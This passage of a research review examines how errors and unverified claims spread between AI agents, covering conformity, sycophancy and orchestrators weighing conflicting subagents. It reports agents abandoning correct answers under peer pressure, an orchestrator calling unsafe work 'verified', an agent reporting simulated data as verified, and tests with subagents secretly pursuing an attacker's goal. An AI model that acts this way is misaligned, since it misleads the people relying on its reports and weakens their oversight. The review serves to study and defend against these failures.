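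The format can make a weak claim look stronger. A number in a labelled field looks validated, and a complete command looks ready to run. Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering. The next agent can still become suspicious, for example if the figure conflicts with something else it reads, but it has to rediscover a doubt that an earlier agent had.

Their paper is mainly a position paper, but it includes a test in which a model received another agent's output with or without a signal of how uncertain that output was. The signal reduced overconfidence in every model they tried. This shows that agents respond to such a signal, but not that they respond in the right cases, since a warning attached to every output would also reduce overconfidence.

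Even when an agent labels a claim "unverified", the label may be lost the next time the claim is rewritten. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how often this happens in ordinary summaries and in memory notes, the shortened records that agents keep for later use. Each test claim was that somebody had authorised an action, such as resetting a password, and each was labelled "UNVERIFIED" and attributed to the agent that had made it. Small open models rewrote the claims without being told to hide anything. Two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then judged whether a reader could still tell that the authorisation was unverified.

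Of 60 summaries, 10 to 13 percent lost that information completely, depending on the judge, and 17 percent either lost or weakened it. Most of the losses came from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which dropped the information in five to seven of its 12 summaries. Three of the other four models never dropped it. One failed summary read "Reset the CEO's password and send the new password, as per authorization", which presents somebody's assertion as an established fact.

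Memory notes lost the status much more often. Five models each wrote 50 notes, and the share that lost it ranged from 36 percent for Mistral-7B to 90 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, which had kept it in all 12 of its summaries. The two tests used different scenarios, but the contrast suggests that the kind of rewriting matters at least as much as the model. A memory note has to be very short, and a qualifier is easy to cut.

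Searching only for the label would have exaggerated the problem. The word "UNVERIFIED" was missing from 60 to 100 percent of the memory notes, but some of them conveyed the same thing in other words, such as "this has not been verified". A text can also keep a caveat but lose what it applies to, as in one statement that the action "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, marked 75 percent of the summaries as having lost the unverified status, about six times the stronger judges' figure, so an orchestrator that used a weak model to look for missing caveats would get many false alarms.

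Larger models probably keep the label more often than these small ones, but even a modest rate of loss adds up over several handoffs. If each summary drops the label 12 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 53 percent of labels are left after five summaries. The claims are still there, and the final reader cannot tell a checked claim from one that has lost its label. Hu recommends storing the status as separate data attached to the claim, so that no agent has to remember to copy it.

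### Chains in which errors shrank

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that hallucination decreased on average as responses passed from agent to agent, unlike studies in which errors grow. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. They split each response into separate claims and scored the response for hallucination from 0 (best) to 1, based on how well the claims matched a set of reference facts and on a language model's verdict. The average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains.

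The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2 percent of them and brought another 19.4 percent closer to the facts. It left 21.3 percent as wrong as before and made 7.3 percent worse. On this evidence, a second agent is more likely to improve a bad claim than to make it worse.

Part of the improvement came from agents deleting 11.4 percent of claims. In another 3.8 percent, they damaged or removed correct information. Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. A single agent that could consult retrieved documents had a worse hallucination score than the chains but better factual accuracy, at about 0.8.

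The order of the models may explain another part of the fall in score. In the main experiment, each model's average score matches the score for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. The score could therefore have fallen simply because Llama writes more cautiously than GPT-5.3. Jamshidi and colleagues also ran the three models in all six possible orders, so the effect of position can be separated from the effect of the model. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and 0.33 or 0.34 when it went last. That drop of 0.08 or 0.09 is more than half of the original fall of 0.15, so chains can reduce error, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

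The most important difference from the framework tests is probably that the later agents in these chains could check the earlier answers. Every agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and had to answer that same question. The topics were also familiar to language models, so if the first agent made a mistake about photosynthesis, the second could compare it with its own knowledge. In the framework tests, each agent had a different job, and none of them could tell that the notice about the data source was out of date.

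The studies also measured different things. *From Spark to Fire* followed one planted error, while the hallucination score is an average over everything in a response. That average can fall even if one particular error survives to the end. A better average may be enough for an orchestrator writing a general overview, but if the whole answer depends on the revenue figure, that one claim has to be right.

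A later experiment produced both results. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, had six agents answer 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, reading one another's responses between rounds. When the only errors were the agents' own, the hallucination rate in the last round was 0.94 times the rate in the first, a slight improvement. When one agent planted false claims in the first round, the rate grew by a factor of 1.28. When two agents planted matching claims, it grew by a factor of only 1.12, so the number of agents behind a false claim doesn't by itself determine how much the error grows.

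The rate also depended on how the agents were connected. With planted errors, it grew by a factor of 1.18 when the agents formed a ring, 1.37 when they all read one another and 1.45 when a few agents had most of the connections. The last arrangement is the closest to an orchestrator with its subagents, although Jamshidi did not test a pure star.

In the propagation model, the recovery rate seems to depend on the claim as much as on the agents. A mistake about photosynthesis has a high recovery rate because almost any later agent can recognise it. The invented revenue figure has a recovery rate close to zero because it looks plausible and no model can recall the true number from memory. Adding a reviewer or another link to the chain will help with the photosynthesis mistake, but it will help with the revenue figure only if the new agent can open the filing.

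## Why do agents abandon correct answers when their peers disagree?

The competitors subagent accepted the $412 million figure because it knew nothing else about the company's revenue. But even agents that have already worked out the right answer, which should be harder to mislead, often give it up when others disagree. Changing an answer because other agents gave a different one is called conformity. Psychologists have studied conformity in people since the 1950s, and many experiments on language models copy the design of those studies.

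### From Asch's lines to scripted peers

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers which of three lines was as long as a standard line. Each volunteer answered after several people who secretly worked for Asch and who all gave the same wrong answer on most trials. The task was easy, but volunteers facing a majority of three gave wrong answers 33.3 percent of the time, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). Larger majorities had no greater effect. A single ally who gave the right answer cut the error rate from about 32 to 5.5 percent, according to Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

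In conformity experiments on language models, the peers are usually scripted. The model answers a question alone, then sees the question again with lines such as "Mary: I go with (B)", and gives a final answer. Researchers write these lines, so they can decide how many peers agree and whether the peers are right. But scripted peers cannot reply, and in many experiments they give no reasons.

### Trust and doubt in BenchForm

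*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, an early systematic test of conformity in language models. It has 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions and five protocols. In the baseline, called Raw, the model answers alone. In the other four, it answers after six scripted agents. The six all give the right answer in Correct Guidance and the same wrong answer in Wrong Guidance. Trust and Doubt begin with several rounds on earlier questions. In Trust, the six agents get the earlier questions right and the last one wrong. Doubt reverses this pattern.

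For the three misleading protocols, the conformity rate is the share of questions that a model answered correctly alone but wrongly in the group. Across the largest models from five series, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, it averaged 23.5 percent in Wrong Guidance, 31.3 percent in Trust and 47.2 percent in Doubt. A wrong majority was more persuasive when the peers had a good record, which is reasonable. In Doubt, however, the peers were right in the last round, so a model that lost its correct answer was moving away from them rather than conforming. Distrust of peers can therefore also lead an agent to abandon a correct answer.

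Models became easier to mislead as the number of earlier rounds increased. Llama 3 70B's Trust rate rose from 33.9 percent after one round to 44.4 percent after five. The size of the majority mattered more, and the biggest change usually came when no dissenters remained. Qwen2 72B was an exception, because a single dissenter raised its Trust rate from about 30 to 40 percent.

Larger models were generally more independent. The independence rate, the share of a model's correct answers that survive both Trust and Doubt, rose from 19.6 percent for Qwen2 7B to 57.6 percent for Qwen2 72B. A system prompt (an agent's standing instructions) that encouraged independent thinking raised this rate by about 11 points for both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B. Asking for a double-check halved Llama's Trust rate to 22.8 percent but raised Qwen's from 30.5 to 45 percent.

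Weng and colleagues also asked the models to explain answers where they had conformed. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the influence of its peers in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2 72B did so in only 7 of 260. An orchestrator therefore can't reliably detect conformity by asking a subagent why it changed its answer.

### Conforming to be right or to fit in

Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which someone treats other people's answers as evidence, from normative conformity, in which someone goes along to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. The two are hard to tell apart when a question has a correct answer, because the peers might know that answer.

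In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) used a question with no correct answer. They told six models that a meeting of 20 participants would vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave each model a private preference for one fruit and said that other participants preferred the alternative. The researchers then changed a sentence or two about the circumstances and counted how often each model voted with its peers.

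Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was named than when it was secret. The named ballot hardly affected GPT-5.1, but it conformed much more when told that the vote would count in its performance review. The review increased conformity in five models, and the prospect of continuing to work with the same colleagues increased it in four. None of these details is evidence about which fruit to choose, so the extra conformity looks normative. Five models also conformed more when told that the peers had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, which is a sensible reason to listen to them. None of the changes affected Llama 3.1 8B.

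Bito and colleagues then compared how the named ballot and the better-informed peers affected the internal states of Llama 3.1 70B. Through roughly the first 25 of the model's layers (the successive stages of its computation), the two influences shifted those states in different directions. This preliminary analysis suggests that the same change of vote can come about in different ways.

The model may be predicting what a person in such a meeting would do, and giving way about fruit has no consequences, so these results don't show that it wants acceptance. But a brief that mentions colleagues and evaluations could still put the same pressure on a subagent to agree, without giving it any more evidence.

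### Which wrong answers attract frontier models

Newer models also conform, but mainly to answers they find plausible. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times, which showed which words it chose most often. For the "______ destruction of the rainforest", GPT-6 Luna's most frequent choice was "relentless".

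The model then chose between that favourite and another word, with two unsuitable words as fillers. It chose first alone, then again after seeing the answers of scripted participants, who had all picked the word it had chosen less often. The shift is how much more often the model chose that word after seeing their answers.

| Alternative to the model's favourite word | Average shift with ten participants |
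|---|---|
| A word the model often wrote itself | 49 points |
| A word it never wrote, close in meaning | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never wrote, far in meaning | 0 points |

A single participant shifted models 22 points towards their own alternative words. The average shifts grew as the number of participants rose to five, and changed little between five and ten. With ten participants, the shift towards models' own alternative words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

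Several words can fill such a blank, so a model that switches to a near-synonym hasn't made a mistake. Still, the pattern suggests that agents may adopt their peers' errors when those errors are plausible. An agent that has found revenue of $389 million in a filing would probably reject a peer's figure of $4 trillion, but it might accept $412 million. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou point out that someone could also mislead a model through a series of small, plausible steps.

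### Peers presented as the same model

Soffer and colleagues tested whether models defer more to peers from their own model family. They asked 12 open-weight models nine sets of questions and showed them seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer. When the prompt didn't identify the peers, the models conformed 13.3 percent of the time. This rose to 16.4 percent when the prompt presented the peers as models of the same family, such as Llama, and fell to 6.9 percent when it presented them as GPT models.

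The fall in conformity with outsiders is statistically significant, but the rise with a model's own family is not. Ten of the 12 models did conform more to their own family, and the rise becomes significant without Llama 3.2 3B, which already conformed unusually often. That result is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than a planned test because it depends on dropping a model after seeing the results. The fall occurs even when the groups are meaningless. Conformity dropped to 4.2 percent when the prompt put the model in "Group Blue" and its peers in "Group Green".

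A family name tells the model nothing about who is right on a given question. If anything, an agent should give less weight to agreement within its own family, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes ("When does agreement among subagents count as evidence?"). Asking the models to reason before answering reduced conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3 to 6.7 percent and removed most of the effect of the labels. (How identity labels affect an orchestrator's choice between subagents is a subject for the next section.)

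Asch's ally doesn't reliably help language models. In the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, a correct ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. But an ally helped much more in *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026), which used questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with high confidence. The model abandoned 75.75 percent of its answers when three scripted peers argued for a wrong one, but only 5.25 percent when one of the three argued for the right answer instead. The studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so it isn't clear why their results differ. Kumarappan and Mujoo could give their dissenter the right answer because they knew it, and an orchestrator usually doesn't.

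They also found that the channel matters. The same three arguments succeeded 98 percent of the time when they arrived as tool output rather than in a user's message. This is a concern for any orchestrator that receives subagents' reports as tool output.

### How sycophancy differs from conformity

Suppose an agent reads in a filing that revenue was $389 million, while three other agents say $412 million. If it changes its answer because they disagree, it has conformed. The change is a justified update if one of them points to a corrected filing and the agent reads it before changing its answer. The agent may also endorse $412 million just to avoid an argument, even though its job was to check the figure. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) calls this inter-agent sycophancy, defined as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of an agent's assigned task.

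An agent's answers show whether it conformed to its peers, but sycophancy depends on why it agreed, which is hard to observe. It is more practical to test whether the agent switches to wrong answers as readily as to right ones. An agent that weighs its peers' answers well should switch more often when they are right.

In BenchForm, Qwen2 7B corrected 98.7 percent of its wrong answers when its peers were right and gave up 95.3 percent of its right answers when they were wrong. It was about as likely to switch in either case, a likelihood ratio of about 1, so its switches add almost nothing to what the peers already said. Llama 3.1 405B corrected 29 percent and gave up 10 percent, a ratio of 2.9, so its switches give some information about whether the peers are right.

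Smaller models did worse in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* by Qu, Fu and Hu (2026). Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were slightly more likely to switch to their peers' answer when it was wrong than when it was right. They gave up 62.9 percent of their right answers when six peers agreed on a wrong one, but corrected only 51.5 percent of their wrong answers when six peers agreed on the right one.

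Qu and colleagues emphasise a larger gap, measured against a mixed group of peers. Peers who agreed on a wrong answer raised harmful switches by 47.3 points, while peers who agreed on the right answer raised helpful ones by only 18.8. But the right answer already led in the mixed group, where three members gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. Qu and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, and that a bare answer may not be enough to correct a mistake.

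Peers can also lead a model that is already wrong to share their mistake. When a model started with a wrong answer and its peers agreed on a wrong answer, it ended up with theirs 56.8 percent of the time. In group discussions, a single harmful switch can turn a gain into a loss, according to *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026).

Prompting the models to reflect and revise made them switch answers less often, but no better at judging when to switch. The prompt cut harmful switches from 63.9 to 41.2 percent, but it also cut helpful ones from 52.7 to 33.4 percent. Step-by-step reasoning had a similar drawback.

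### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Yao and colleagues used system prompts to set how agreeable each agent was, on a scale of eight levels. A level 1 "troublemaker" was told to reason independently and be willing to disagree, and a level 8 "peacemaker" to maximise agreement even if accuracy suffered. Two or three agents, running on Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B, debated multiple-choice questions for five rounds. The researchers searched through combinations of levels for the debaters. Separately, they gave the debaters no special instructions and varied the level of a judge that chose among their answers.

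Their main measure is disagreement collapse. A debate that begins with the agents disagreeing and at least one of them right counts as a collapse if they don't all end up right or, when a judge decides the answer, if the judge doesn't choose the right one. Collapse was common on both MMLU Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, even when the agents had no instructions about agreeableness.

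| Arrangement | Collapse on MMLU Pro | Collapse on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Two debaters, no judge | 55–63% | 80–86% |
| Three debaters, no judge | 27–37% | 43–52% |
| Two debaters and a judge | 37–46% | 36–41% |
| Three debaters and a judge | 31–51% | 39–59% |

With two debaters, part of the large apparent improvement from adding a judge comes from how collapse is defined. Without a judge, two agents that still disagree at the end count as a collapse, even though neither has given in, whereas a judge always has to choose an answer. Choosing at random between a right and a wrong answer would give a collapse rate of 50 percent, so these judges did only somewhat better than chance.

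The worst combinations usually consisted of very agreeable debaters. The best had lower levels overall and often combined a peacemaker with a troublemaker, which is the mixture that Yao and colleagues recommend. The evidence for that mixture is thin. Two copies of Qwen scored between 81.98 and 83.87 percent on CommonsenseQA depending on their levels, and 83.62 percent with no special instructions. When Qwen debated Llama on the same questions, accuracy was highest with two troublemakers. Anyone who picks the best of several dozen combinations will also find small gains by luck. The safer advice is to avoid a group made up entirely of peacemakers. (Whether debate is more accurate than voting is a separate question, which "Does debate between subagents remove false claims?" takes up.)

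Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini score how much each agent echoed the others, from 0 for independent reasoning to 100 for pure echo. Debaters with higher scores abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. For judges, the correlation between echoing and collapse was 0.64. These figures probably overstate the connection, because an agent that has just adopted a peer's answer is likely to appear to be echoing.

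Changing how agreeable the judge was made little difference. On CommonsenseQA, for example, accuracy in the mixed groups stayed at around 86 to 87 percent. One possible reason is that a judge can't agree with everyone when the debaters disagree. An orchestrator is in much the same position, so telling it to be less agreeable probably won't make it much better at choosing between conflicting reports.

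### Approval, repetition and doubt

A common explanation for sycophancy is that developers train chat models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested this explanation on four model families under three kinds of peer pressure, comparing each chat model with its base model, which has learned only to predict text. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the base model gave up its correct answers at least as often as the chat model. In one of these, the base version of Qwen gave up 92 percent of its correct answers and the chat version gave up 37.9 percent.

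Approval training therefore can't be the main source of this behaviour, at least in these small models, and the full training process may even reduce it. Approval training could still strengthen the tendency in other settings. A base model can also side with the majority simply because it predicts likely text, and when a text states that three models agree on an answer, the most likely continuation is that answer.

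Seeing a wrong answer stated in the prompt seems to matter more than whether it comes from peers. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) removed the peers and repeated a line giving a wrong answer, "The answer is B", six times. Six small models then abandoned 66.5 percent of their correct answers, compared with 10.3 percent when asked only to double-check and 19.7 percent after six neutral lines. Attributing the wrong answer to numbered people lowered the rate to 57.4 percent, while attributing it to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4 percent.

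Hu and Qu describe this as an effect of repeated text, but repetition may not be the important factor. In a separate test with two of the models, a single unattributed line overturned 91.6 percent of correct answers, while six identical lines overturned 74.7 percent. One named speaker overturned 51.3 percent, and six named speakers overturned 62.7 percent. A single unattributed line was therefore more persuasive than six named speakers. The models assigned their new wrong answers an average probability of 0.92.

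Doubt about the original answer plays a part too. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured it by asking each question 50 or 100 times and calculating the entropy of the answers:

*H = −Σ p log₂ p*

Here *p* is the share of answers for each option. *H* is 0 if the model always chooses the same option and 1 if it splits evenly between two. A simulated user then suggested a new option, and the researchers recorded how often the model switched. On economics questions, the average switch rate across seven models was 10.1 percent when *H* was 0 and 37.6 percent when *H* was above 0. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 5.5 and 21.9 percent. The gap was smaller on medical questions, where models often switched even when *H* was 0.

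This experiment used pushback from a user, so peers might have a different effect. Doubt is also only part of the explanation, because in Hu and Qu's experiment the bare assertion overturned more than half of the answers that models had given a probability above 0.99. But doubt fits the results from frontier models, which moved furthest towards words they already used.

### When deferring is reasonable

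An agent can be right to give way to a majority. Suppose there are two possible revenue figures, and every agent independently picks the right one 80 percent of the time. Each agent's answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. If one agent supports $389 million and three support $412 million, the odds in favour of $389 million are 4 / 4³, or 1 to 16, so the lone agent should switch.

Now suppose the lone agent has read the filing, and such readings are right 99 percent of the time. Its answer has a ratio of 99, so the odds are 99 / 64 and it should keep its answer with 61 percent confidence. If the other three agents copied the figure from the same brief, they count as one source, so the odds become 99 / 4 and its confidence should be 96 percent. Whether to defer therefore depends on how the peers got their answer and whether they worked independently, which scripted experiments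 rarely specify. Some of the switches that researchers count as harmful would have been reasonable, given what the model knew.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models defer to users for much the same reason they accept other new information. They attached a false claim to questions that four frontier models could answer, and varied the claim's source. The models followed experts and reference works more often than users, and they followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. They deferred to users about as often when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would, which is hard to explain if the models are seeking the user's approval.

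The objection is strong, but it doesn't excuse every abandoned answer. In one of Hu and Qu's tests, models abandoned 52 percent of their correct answers after seeing a wrong answer described as an "unrelated random string", which a careful reader would ignore. Models respond to how reliable a source appears, and in a system of agents that appearance may come only from a sentence in a prompt.

Making an agent less deferential can therefore also make it worse at learning. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 accepted 21 percent of a user's suggestions, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the source was described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still accepted only 27 percent of suggestions, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5, even though half of the suggestions were correct. Prompts designed to reduce sycophancy lowered both rates. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational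 Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for other methods, and evidence that both behaviours depend on some of the same parts of the model.

An orchestrator can avoid some of this trade-off by collecting and recording each subagent's answer before showing it anyone else's. If a subagent later switches, the orchestrator should ask what new evidence it has. If the subagent can point only to the other agents' answers, the orchestrator should not count the switch as further support for those answers.

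## When subagents contradict each other, what do orchestrators go by?

Suppose the finance subagent reports revenue of $412 million, the competitors subagent reports seeing $389 million in a filing, and neither defers to the other. The orchestrator has to choose a figure, investigate the conflict or ignore it. In experiments, orchestrators often stayed with the subagent they already preferred, and the model name attached to a report affected which subagent they preferred. In many cases, they never received the report that would have exposed the problem.

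### One risky subagent out of four

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, built a set of 1,890 tasks called TrustFork. In each task, an orchestrator relies entirely on four subagents because it cannot read or change the files itself. Three of the subagents work for the user, and the fourth has private instructions to ignore a danger, pursue an attacker's goal or seek control of the work. A typical task is to install an add-on that turns out to be unsafe.

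The researchers tested eight models as orchestrators in up to three harnesses, the software that starts the subagents and returns their reports. This gave 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged each run. It agreed with human experts on whether the risky subagent had prevailed despite contrary evidence in 92.7 percent of a sample of 96 runs.

Across the 16 systems, orchestrators acted on the risky response an average of 72.0 percent of the time even when another subagent's evidence contradicted it. The rate ranged from 48 percent for MiniMax-M3 in one harness to 100 percent for Kimi-K2.6. GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the strongest models in the test, had a rate of 48.6 percent in the OpenCode harness.

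This broad measure counts a run if the orchestrator adopted the contradicted advice or left the risky subagent in charge of the work, even if no damage followed. Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K2.6 had the highest rates in OpenCode but the lowest scores for final harm, so they would have looked like the safest of the eight if judged only by damage. The risky subagents were also working against the user, and orchestrators might side less often with one that had simply made a mistake.

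In one run, GPT-5.6-Luna, acting as the orchestrator, let a subagent decide how to respond to criticism of its own work. It had asked that subagent to document an add-on and another to review the result. The reviewer warned that the add-on still contained unsafe instructions that could run. The orchestrator passed the review to the first subagent, which left the instructions in place. The orchestrator then reported the work as verified.

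In tasks where at least one response was unsafe, consulting all four subagents cut the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8 to 33.5 percent, but the share of tasks in which the risk reached the final result fell by only five percentage points. One reason is that the extra reports often agreed with the risky one. Evidence for the risky response appeared in 64.5 percent of tasks, up from 39.0 percent, while evidence against it rose from 16.2 to 35.2 percent. With all four consulted, a safer response was available in 84.0 percent of tasks where one subagent recommended something dangerous, but it decided the outcome in 25.0 percent.

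### What a displayed name changes

The orchestrator in TrustFork chooses from a list of subagents. Depending on the task, the list may show each subagent's model name, its tier (a top model or a cheaper one) or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers could change these labels without changing the models behind them.

The orchestrator obtained the risky response in 25.9 percent of tasks when family labels were truthful and in 74.6 percent when they were reversed, so that relatives appeared as outsiders and outsiders as relatives. Swapping two subagents' model names had a smaller effect, but it persisted after contrary evidence arrived, raising the share of tasks in which orchestrators adopted the risky response from 58.0 to 69.9 percent.

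Part of the jump from 25.9 to 74.6 percent could come from which models were in the group rather than from the labels. Each scenario has 63 tasks, which is the number of combinations of seven label settings, three risky goals and three consultation rules. That leaves no tasks for varying the mix of models separately, and the models change along with the labels in the researchers' paired examples.

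The team also tested three defences with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator. One hid the names, one proved to the orchestrator that the names were genuine, and one forced a check before any change to the files. The team scored eight kinds of failure in each of three harnesses, for 24 comparisons. Final harm is scored from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

| Defence | Comparisons improved, out of 24 | Final harm in OpenCode | Final harm in OpenClaw | Final harm in Pi |
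|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide the names | 20 | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Prove the names genuine | 11 | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before acting | 14 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Hiding the names helped most consistently, probably because the orchestrator then had little to go by except the reports' contents. It missed fewer dangers and reassigned work sooner after new evidence. But final harm rose slightly in two of the three harnesses, so hiding names improved the orchestrator's decisions more clearly than it improved the results. Proving the names genuine raised final harm in all three. A certificate can prove which model wrote a report, but that model can still have bad instructions or a bad source, and the certificate may make its report look more trustworthy than it is.

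In TrustFork, names did not indicate which subagent was risky, so the orchestrator lost nothing useful when they were removed. In a real system, a stronger model may well be right more often. Hiding its name discards that information, which is useful if the system has measured it ("Should reports be weighted by confidence or by track record?").

Superficial features other than names also matter. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave one agent the opinions of five others and asked it for a final answer. Most models coped when one or two peers argued for a wrong answer, but their accuracy fell sharply when three did. A single wrong peer also reduced accuracy more when its argument was longer. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, so the effects may differ in size in newer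 ones.

A subagent seems to persuade more by giving a reason than by sounding certain. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and found that they abandoned 22.8 percent of their correct answers when four peers agreed on a wrong one. The figure fell to 18.6 percent when the peers said they were certain and rose to 24.9 percent when they added a one-line reason. Giving weight to reasons is sensible, but in these tests the reasons supported wrong answers.

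### Objections that never reach the orchestrator

An orchestrator can respond to a contradiction only if it detects one. In TrustFork, 73.2 percent of tasks produced no evidence against any response when the orchestrator chose how many subagents to consult. The figure was 48.8 percent when it had to consult all four. The orchestrator never reassigned the work without such evidence.

The harness sometimes caused the loss. The orchestrator could see a safer response in 65.6 percent of tasks in OpenCode but only 20.0 percent in OpenClaw, even when OpenClaw had started every subagent the orchestrator asked for. The rate also depended on the orchestrator's model. Within OpenClaw, it was 61.0 percent with GLM-5.2 and 7.0 percent with MiniMax-M2.5. It is worth checking that an orchestrator receives all the reports before rewriting its prompt to make it more careful.

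Subagents can also leave out the fact that matters. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted failures in the use of tools and evidence. Agents failed to find the evidence they needed, or to connect it to the right question, in 715 runs. In 300 runs, a relevant result was available but agents ignored it or didn't share it. They misread a result in only 14 runs.

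Psychologists use a test called a hidden profile to study how groups handle facts that only some members know. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) adapted it for language models in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*. In the test, a group has to choose between options. The facts everyone knows favour the wrong one, and the facts that point to the right one are scattered among the members. The group can succeed only if members mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

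In August 2026 Anthropic reported results for groups of four agents that chose between two options in hiring, investment or property decisions. The agents discussed the choice and then voted, in 400 episodes per model. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85 percent of the time. Groups running on Anthropic's other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly 100 percent of the time.

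The models could evidently weigh the facts once they had them all, but they failed in how they shared them. Anthropic compares this to human groups, in which people either never mention a fact that only they know, or mention it and drop it once the others agree with each other.

An orchestrator is better placed than a member of such a group because it can collect every report before anyone discusses anything. If the reports contain all the facts, it is then like the single agent that has them. But if four subagents each send back just a recommendation, all four may recommend the worse option. An orchestrator should therefore ask for the facts behind a recommendation, including any that count against it. The competitors subagent might have come across the $389 million figure and left it out because its brief asked only about market share.

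### Evidence that agents have and don't use

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Claude read the full log of each run to find where the error entered and whether anything before the failure contradicted it. It found such evidence in 68 runs, or 72 percent.

Agents acted on the evidence in 7 of those 68 runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. These 60 runs are 88 percent of the 68. In one of them, an agent assigned to verify some distances noted that they were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

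The study looked only at failures, so the 88 percent doesn't measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. A run in which an agent noticed the evidence and corrected the error would probably have succeeded and been left out. Also, no human checked Claude's labels. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the source collection, a content filter stopped the orchestrator early, so some agents may have had less chance to use the evidence they had.

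In 32 of the 68 runs, the agents already had the contrary evidence when they made the error. More searching would not have helped in those runs, but comparing the claim with that evidence might have. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have found the error in 74 percent of the 95 runs. They didn't rerun the agents with such a reviewer, so we don't know how many failures it would have prevented.

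Noticing a problem did not fix it either. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a retry or a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, and the problem came back in another form. The orchestrator makes the same mistake if it reacts to the two revenue figures by asking for a better market-share estimate but still supplies $412 million in the brief.

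### Corrections that come too late

In TrustFork, when contrary evidence arrived and the orchestrator changed course before the first action, the risk still reached the final result in 13.4 percent of tasks. When it changed course after that action, the figure was 56.5 percent. Once a subagent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1 percent of cases.

Orchestrators often checked only after acting, or not at all. They made an independent check before acting in 46.8 percent of tasks in OpenCode, 37.0 percent in Pi and 19.0 percent in OpenClaw. Models differed most within OpenClaw, where GLM-5.2 checked first in 62.7 percent of tasks and let the risk through in 10.2 percent, while MiniMax-M2.5 checked first in 7.5 percent and let it through in 56.8 percent. GLM-5.2 may also have made better decisions in other ways, so checking first may not explain the whole gap.

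A research report is easier to repair than a deleted file, but if an error is found late, all the work that used the wrong figure has to be corrected too. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through and became visible only near the end.

### Why general suspicion and general openness both fail

Like the prompts against sycophancy, telling the orchestrator to be more suspicious of subagents' reports would also make it slower to accept good information. It would resist both a dissenting subagent that has invented a number and one that has read the filing.

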